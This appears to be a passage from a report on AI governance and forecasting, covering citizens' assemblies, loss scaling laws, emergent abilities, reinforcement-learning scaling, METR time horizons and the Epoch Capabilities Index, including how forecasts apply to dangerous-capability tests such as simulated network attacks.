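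Citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, then give them time to question experts and deliberate. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent several weekends on abortion before recommending in 2017 that the country relax its ban. Voters agreed by about two to one the following year.

An assembly chosen by lottery could decide how large a risk of disaster is worth accepting for earlier cures for disease, once experts had explained the estimates. Its members could not judge whether a model's monitoring works, but expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority over how much risk to accept. Landemore argued in earlier work on democracy that a varied group can reach better decisions than a group of like-minded experts, because its members notice different things. The assembly would still depend on whoever selected the experts,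 and where experts disagree as widely as they do about extinction, that selection could decide the outcome.

A global assembly's authority is a harder problem than its competence. The Irish assembly advised a parliament that could call a referendum, but a global assembly would have no parliament to advise and no power over data centres. It would also need members from China who could safely criticise their government. Without them, US officials would have little reason to treat its verdict as independent, and it would do little to increase the trust needed for pacing.

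## Can a model's abilities be predicted before training?

Whoever sets the pace of AI development, whether a company, a regulator or a citizens' assembly, could do so more easily if they knew what a model could do before it was trained. Developers can already forecast a planned model's loss quite well. They have had more trouble forecasting its abilities, though their methods have improved since 2023.

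### The scaling law for loss

The best-known scaling law comes from researchers at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

- *L* is the model's loss at the end of training.
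- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess the next word.
- *A* and *a* determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and *b* do the same for the limited amount of training text.

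Their constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A developer who has ten times that compute and divides the increase equally can use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times the compute |
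| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Predicted loss | about 1.94 | about 1.86 |
| Predicted loss with the constants corrected in 2024 | about 1.97 | about 1.92 |

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to plan a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. It took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, and did better on a wide range of tests. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. One reason the two groups' recommendations differed was that the 2020 experiments used the same training schedule for every run, which understated how well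 short runs could do. The 2020 law fitted the data from those experiments, but following it wasted developers' money.

The 2022 law had a mistake too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Rounding the exponent *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflated the text term by about 13%. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants put the floor *E* at 1.82, which leaves the 70-billion-parameter model with about 0.16 of removable loss, compared with 0.25 under the original constants. They also imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, while the original constants implied about 70. Hoffmann and colleagues had nevertheless used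 20 for Chinchilla, based on their two other methods.

Predicting far beyond existing data is harder than describing that data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the full set of original runs well, but that its forecasts get worse as the compute gap widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts. Developers planning a run that uses more compute than any before it always have to forecast across such a gap.

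### From loss to abilities

Loss is a poor guide to a model's abilities, partly because it is an average over all the tokens the model predicts. A model with loss *L* gives the correct next token a probability of *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>, on a geometric average. With the original constants, ten times the compute raises that probability from 14.4% to 15.5%. Nobody could tell from this change whether the larger model can add three-digit numbers or break into a network. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a single skill can change greatly while the average hardly changes.

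OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast both loss and a practical skill. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, then its most advanced model, on some of its own code that was not in the training data. It based the prediction on a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

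OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. It used each problem's pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute, and extrapolated it from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded its forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the results for the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

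OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of these groups. The method worked only on problems that small models could solve at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a trend from scores that are all zero. It therefore could not predict performance on problems that small models never solved, which are the ones where a new ability would show up.

The report also describes a task on which extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline in performance. In "hindsight neglect", a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even when the bet turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, apparently because the outcome influenced their answers more. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. It also reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its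 predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. It did not report having forecast that improvement. OpenAI kept the model's size, training compute and data secret, so outsiders could not repeat the forecasts it did make.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The year before, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> training operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10<sup>23</sup>. Some training methods also helped only large models. Teaching models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion.

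Their most telling case is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and even its developers misjudged why. They suspected its basic design and suggested building a large model of a different kind, but the problem was a lack of scale. Google later trained PaLM, which had much the same design as GPT-3 but used about eight times the compute, and it did better than chance.

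Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are correct. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

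| Accuracy on each token | Exact matches on ten-token answers |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 0.1% |
| 0.7 | about 3% |
| 0.9 | about 35% |
| 0.97 | about 74% |

Accuracy on each token improves steadily down the table, but a researcher who saw only the second column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Small tests strengthen this impression. If a model answers 0.1% of questions correctly, it has about a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it seems completely unable to do the task.

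Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the option the model rates most likely is correct and none otherwise. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by scoring them strictly enough.

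Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell while the models' scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what model size the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that scores jumped on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get every token of a long answer right.

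Later evidence suggests that scoring explains many jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on two broad multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. Performance began to improve only once loss fell below a certain level, whether it was scored by plain accuracy or by smooth measures. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), reports that researchers have also observed sharp transitions within single training runs, both in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings.

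A tipping point in loss would help forecasters because they can predict loss. But they can only learn where the tipping point is from a model that has already passed it. So a company that is catching up could use it to predict when its own model will gain an ability, but the leading company could not.

### Tasks that must succeed as a whole

With dangerous tasks, the strict scoring that Schaeffer and his co-authors blame for the mirage is often the appropriate kind. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack has not taken over the network. If each step succeeded independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the whole attack would be as follows:

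| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | about 3% |
| 92% | about 7% |
| 95% | about 19% |
| 98% | about 52% |

A forecaster who expected 95% success at each step, plus or minus three points, would have to give a range of 7% to 52% for the whole attack. Success at each step may therefore improve predictably while the success of the whole attack remains very uncertain. A low success rate can also be dangerous, because an attacker with a 3% chance of success who can try 100 times without being stopped will probably succeed at least once.

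Real attacks don't follow this arithmetic exactly. A model can retry a failed step or find a way around it, which makes the whole attack easier than the table suggests. One difficult step can also stop the whole attack, as when Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems of AISI's industrial simulation. An evaluator can benefit from the smoothness that Schaeffer and his co-authors found only by knowing the steps and measuring each one, including the step most likely to stop the model. That is possible for a known kind of attack but much harder for a new one.

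### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Gentler scoring also helped less than it first seemed to. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), the same three researchers and several others tested five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They checked, question by question, how closely each measure of performance tracked training compute.

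They began with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it might write. On a benchmark of difficult school science questions, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. They then divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the options on offer. The proportion of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting these shares into right-or-wrong scores weakened the relationship with compute further.

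The cause is the probability that models place on wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 10%, with the rest spread over other things it might write. A larger model gives the correct option 30% and that wrong option 35%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the small model did. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict the probability of the right option and also those of the wrong options, which fluctuate as models grow. The 2023 paper used a smooth scoring rule to make jumps disappear, but that rule did not solve this problem because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that researchers might find scaling laws for wrong answers too.

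### Forecasting particular tasks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers call the tasks that people want models to do "downstream" tasks, to distinguish them from predicting text. By 2025 several groups had reported simple laws linking loss to downstream scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in one of these studies and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse as models grew, improved and then declined, showed no trend, were too erratic to reveal one, or jumped suddenly.

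Minor choices could also change the result. When Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of training text on a question-answering task, one seemed better when they measured loss on web pages, and the other when they used computer code. Two research teams had tested models on the same benchmark of common-sense questions, but their set-ups differed, including in the number of answer options. One team's results followed a clean law, while the other's went up and down.

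The 39% figure comes from testing one simple type of law on fairly small models. The other 61% of tasks may be predictable by other methods, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. Some have appeared since. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple fitted a law directly from compute to the logarithm of accuracy. This extrapolated better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, because errors in the first stage carry over into the second. They checked it on models with up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of training text to parameters fixed for the simplest version of the law.

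*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a small AI system instead of a formula to forecast a model's accuracy. The system is trained on the histories of publicly available models and predicts how a model's accuracy will continue from how it has changed so far. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Because it needs part of a model's accuracy record, it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a training run than to deciding whether to begin one.

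The problem of small models that score zero remained until van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information out of them. They give each model some help, such as the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words blanked out. A model that never solves a problem alone may solve it with half the solution in front of it, and its accuracy rises smoothly as the amount of help increases. In its simplest form, their law is

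accuracy = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*uC* + *vH* + *w*)</sup>)

where *C* is the logarithm of compute, *H* is the amount of help, and *u*, *v* and *w* are constants fitted to the small models. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for a large model working alone.

The method works because help and compute are roughly interchangeable. Suppose revealing another tenth of the solution improves accuracy as much as tripling the compute. A small model that needs half the solution to solve a quarter of the problems should get the same score without help if it has about 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times the compute.

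In their main test, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast how accurately the largest model in the Delphi series would answer a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The Delphi models were trained in the same way with increasing amounts of compute. The law was fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, whose answers without hints were nearly all wrong. Its forecast was within 3 percentage points of the largest model's accuracy of 25.9%, while the forecast from a standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks of varying difficulty, using hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard approach's worst forecast, based on two small models, was nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

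This is a large improvement, but it came under favourable conditions. In the most accurate forecasts for Delphi, a stronger model that had seen the solution guided the weaker ones, and a company building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use. The forecasts also relied on averaging results from three training runs of each small model. With only one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Every version of the method also needs problems with known solutions, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought of. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that researchers could adapt the method to long tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tried this on safety tests. An evaluator could perhaps give a model the first 20 steps of a known network attack.

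### Reinforcement learning

Forecasts of loss cover only the first stage of making a modern model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and acting as an agent comes from reinforcement learning, and companies have rapidly increased the compute they use for it.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law that describes it. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and found that the pass rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve:

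*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*s*</sup>)

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, *C* is the compute spent, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *s* is the steepness of the curve. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The model's actual progress followed the prediction closely. Three repeated runs of their method gave ceilings that differed by about two percentage points.

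These are small errors, but Khatri and colleagues were extrapolating to only twice the compute, whereas OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 spanned a factor of at least 1,000. Long extrapolations are difficult here because curves with very different ceilings can look almost the same early in training. Imagine two training methods that both start at a pass rate of 30%, with *s* = 2. The first can gain 30 points and gets halfway there after 10,000 GPU-hours. The second can gain 60 points and gets halfway after 14,000. After 2,000 hours, each has gained about 1.2 points. Even after 5,000, the gains are 6 and 6.8 points, a difference that could easily be noise. By 50,000 hours, the first has gained 29 points and the second 56. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also concludes, from experiments, that researchers cannot reliably identify the ceiling until a run has nearly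 reached it.

The ceiling can also depend on details that look trivial. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers to compute the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that were ahead at low compute fell behind as compute increased. Their forecasts were for problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. In runs that used small batches of problems, performance on outside tests stopped improving early while performance on problems from that collection kept rising, so a forecast that was correct for those problems would have been wrong for the outside tests.

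*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also reports that, for a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, models with lower loss before reinforcement learning consistently performed better after it. A developer can therefore use forecast loss to guess which of two planned models will perform better, but forecasting particular abilities from loss is still difficult.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied small networks that learned to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). The average game score did not extrapolate well. They got better results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, counting one network as beating another when it scored higher on the same level. In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points, which on the usual scale means beating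 the weaker network about 78% of the time. This scaling law held for up to 100 times as much compute as the experiments used to derive it, and it helped them train a network that set a record at Craftax.

An Elo forecast predicts how often one system will beat another, but not what either can do. In Craftax, players have to collect materials and make tools before they can attempt later challenges, and a rating does not directly show which challenges a network will complete. For a dangerous ability, the important question would be whether a system will have it. Zheng and colleagues also found that over a range of compute in Craftax, the best network size fell as compute rose, against the overall trend. They concluded that scaling laws probably do not exist for every environment an AI system might learn in.

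### What a developer can promise before training

Before a large training run, a developer can responsibly publish a predicted range for the model's loss, as long as it trains the model the same way as the small models used to make the forecast. If the actual loss falls outside that range, the developer has a reason to stop and investigate, but a loss within the range is little evidence that the model is safe.

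A developer can also forecast a model's score on a particular task that evaluators already know how to measure, but it should be careful about treating the forecast as a guarantee. Suppose its safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 20% on a hacking test, and it forecasts 14%. The hinting study's median error across all its model families and benchmarks was 4.3 points, so half the forecasts missed by more than that. With errors of around 10 points, as in the single-run version of the same study, the model could easily reach the 20% threshold. The forecast would also have to account for reinforcement learning and the tools that users will give the model, which the scaling laws for the first stage of training leave out.

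A developer can commit to how it will act under uncertainty, even though it cannot honestly promise that a model will lack abilities nobody has thought to test for. For example, it could commit to pause training and run a fixed set of tests each time training compute doubles, and to continue only if the results stay below a stated limit. A run with 100 times the compute of the last well-understood model would have about seven pauses. They would not prevent a sudden jump in an ability, but if the tests covered that ability, the developer would discover the jump before using more than twice the compute at which it appeared. The tests would take time and money whether or not anything went wrong, so an embedded evaluator could check this commitment more easily than a forecast.

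Forecasts could still help outsiders decide how far to trust a developer. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped others in the field would do the same. A regulator could require developers to file these predictions with an outside evaluator, along with the compute used for the small models behind them and the expected error. After a few models, outsiders would know how often the developer's forecasts were wrong, and by how much. If the developer later described a dangerous ability as a surprise, the evaluator could check whether the developer had predicted it.

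## Do trends over time show a reliable pace?

For a government estimating how long it has to prepare, the pace of the whole field matters more than a forecast for one planned model. The simplest evidence of that pace is a chart of test results against release dates, which outsiders can draw without the details of a developer's compute or data that a scaling law requires. METR's chart of time horizons has been the most influential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to build support for a slowdown, including from Bernie Sanders.

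### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long its tasks take people. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort items into categories. METR times engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in total, and an automatic scorer checks whether each attempt succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks where it could not get valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded.

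AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, according to *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. METR counts only whether a model succeeds, not how long it takes, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for 27 hours.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

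Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task and *t* is how long the task takes a human. The constant *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) equals *a*/*b*. For example, if *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 0.6, with *t* in minutes, then *a*/*b* is 6 and the horizon is 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64 minutes. The same model would complete about 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of tasks lasting a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon would be about 13 minutes.

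METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR's first chart showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. The best model could then manage tasks of about an hour. METR suspected the pace had already changed, and *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) mentions a possible acceleration to a doubling every four months in 2024. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

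The January 2026 revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time then depended heavily on where the line began:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
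| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR revised its tasks, the longest trend hardly changed, partly because METR kept its original estimates for models released before 2023. The later trends became steeper even though the models were the same. The horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. For models released since 2023, its 95% interval for the doubling time was 107 to 161 days.

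By November 2026, that suite was too easy to measure the best public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), which is much shorter than in the original trend but longer than the 89 days METR had found in January for models released since 2024.

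The 20 months between the first chart and this update allow a rough test of the trend lines. Starting from one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months would give about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would give 32. METR found up to 27 hours. The two measurements used different tasks, but the trend based on six years of data was much less accurate than the tentative one based on recent models.

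### A year from 27 hours

Each of METR's doubling times, applied to a 27-hour horizon, gives a different picture of the near future:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time until the horizon is a working year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | about 90 hours | 43 months |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | about 190 hours | 27 months |
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | 22 months |
| 2.9 months (89 days) | about 470 hours | 18 months |

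At 40 hours a week, 90 hours is a little over two weeks of work and 270 hours is nearly seven. After two years, doubling every seven months gives about 290 hours, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 2,700.

For plans several years ahead, the doubling time matters more than whether today's horizon is 20 hours or 30. If the true horizon today were half of METR's estimate, every date on the 3.6-month line would be later by one doubling, or 3.6 months. Using the seven-month line instead would delay the working-year horizon by 21 months.

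### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because METR's tasks are mostly about software, a change in its trend might reflect progress in programming alone. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners use to compare pupils who have taken different exams.

Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. For example, an old model might score 50% on an easy benchmark and almost nothing on a hard one, while a new model scores nearly 100% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. Neither benchmark can measure the distance between the two models well. A third model that scores 85% on the easy benchmark and 15% on the hard one connects them, so Epoch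 AI can place all three on the same scale. When models score close to the maximum on one benchmark, harder benchmarks extend the scale upwards.

However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, but nobody can translate the two-point differences into days of work. A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, below Fable 5.1's 167.

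Progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is only a quirk of METR's tasks. But when Epoch AI checked several measures for acceleration, the three that had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics. Companies had tried to improve their models in those subjects, which also suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

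Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. But it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so its test could easily have missed a change. Progress was still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis modelled on METR's, finds that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

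That is close to METR's 131 days for models released since 2023, although the two benchmarks give very different horizons. On WeirdML, GPT-4's horizon was 24 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's was 38 hours. On METR's tasks, the same models' horizons were less than 4 minutes and about 12 hours.

### Forecasting with a slope that changes

A straight line fitted to the data up to 2023 would not have predicted the faster pace that followed. Fitting a more flexible curve does not solve this problem. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the January 2026 data and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

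Small changes in the doubling time show how this can happen. Starting from 27 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, the horizon could follow any of these paths:

| | After six months | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 83 hours | 220 hours | 1,100 hours |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 86 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
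| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 90 hours | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

No existing test is precise enough to distinguish a horizon of 83 hours from one of 90, so after six months an observer would not know which path AI was on. After two years, the longest horizon is more than 30 times the shortest. On the accelerating path, the horizon would become infinite after three years, so that curve must stop fitting at some point, but the data cannot show when.

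The pace already shows signs of changing again. METR's inquiry at Anthropic found that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an internal version of Epoch AI's index (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The pace could also fall. If companies sped up progress by spending much more on reinforcement learning, they will find it harder to keep multiplying that spending once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

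The trend is still useful for short forecasts. Over three months, projections using doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months differ by less than the uncertainty in most measurements of a leading model. Over two years, they differ ninefold, so a legislature writing a law that will take effect in two years would do better to tie duties to measured abilities than to dates.

### Saturation and estimated human times

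A law tied to measured abilities needs good measurements, and these have become harder to make. METR can accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time when its test suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would drop, so the fitted curve extends beyond most of the evidence.

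METR's estimates had become much less precise by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it takes 13 months to go from the bottom of that interval to the top. The longer tasks METR added in January had narrowed the interval for the previous model, Opus 4.5, lowering the top from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, if everyone finished on schedule.

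As models come to solve most of the tasks in a test suite, modeling choices that once hardly mattered begin to change the estimated time horizons. METR (2026) reported in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. An error of that kind changes the trend's slope as well as its level.

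The human times are uncertain too. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. These long tasks matter most for judging the newest models.

On 29 November 2026, a pseudonymous analyst checked how much such errors could affect the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the small number of attempts at each task, for tasks that nobody completed, and for people who tried and failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable:

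- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A task that defeats half the people who try it is harder than the successful times suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Even a factor of 2.3 would make dates on the line with a 3.6-month doubling time wrong by only about four months. The slope does change if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would cause such an error, and the public data cannot rule this out.

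If the engineers who timed METR's long tasks were stronger than those who timed the short ones, the long tasks would take an ordinary engineer longer than recorded, and METR's trend would be too slow. For example, if a task recorded as eight hours would take an ordinary engineer 16, and the one-minute tasks are timed correctly, the growth from one minute to that task is about ten doublings instead of nine. The true doubling time is then about 10% shorter than the measured one. Weaker engineers on the long tasks would have the opposite effect.

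Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty generally rose with the time humans needed, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves account for this and predict success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's do.

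The flat stretch may explain part of the apparent acceleration after 2023. GPT-4 was near the bottom of it, and the best models had passed the top by early 2025, so some of their rapid progress may have required only a modest gain in ability. The flat stretch cannot explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, which took place entirely above it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

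### Benchmarks and real work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe tasks with clear instructions and an automatic score, and much paid work has neither. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes they judged, all of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

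METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They also found that models were improving on work that is hard to score, so the weakness in judgement is not fixed.

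How much this gap matters for governance depends on the danger. An AI agent can usually check whether it has broken into a network, so hacking is more like METR's checkable tasks than like designing a useful evaluation. A cybersecurity agency should probably take the faster benchmark trend seriously even if a labour ministry finds that office work is changing slowly.

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks AI models can handle far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. It uses the 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, because an assistant that fails half the time is of limited use. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal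 figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available in September 2026, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By that calculation, the models could reliably handle internal tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

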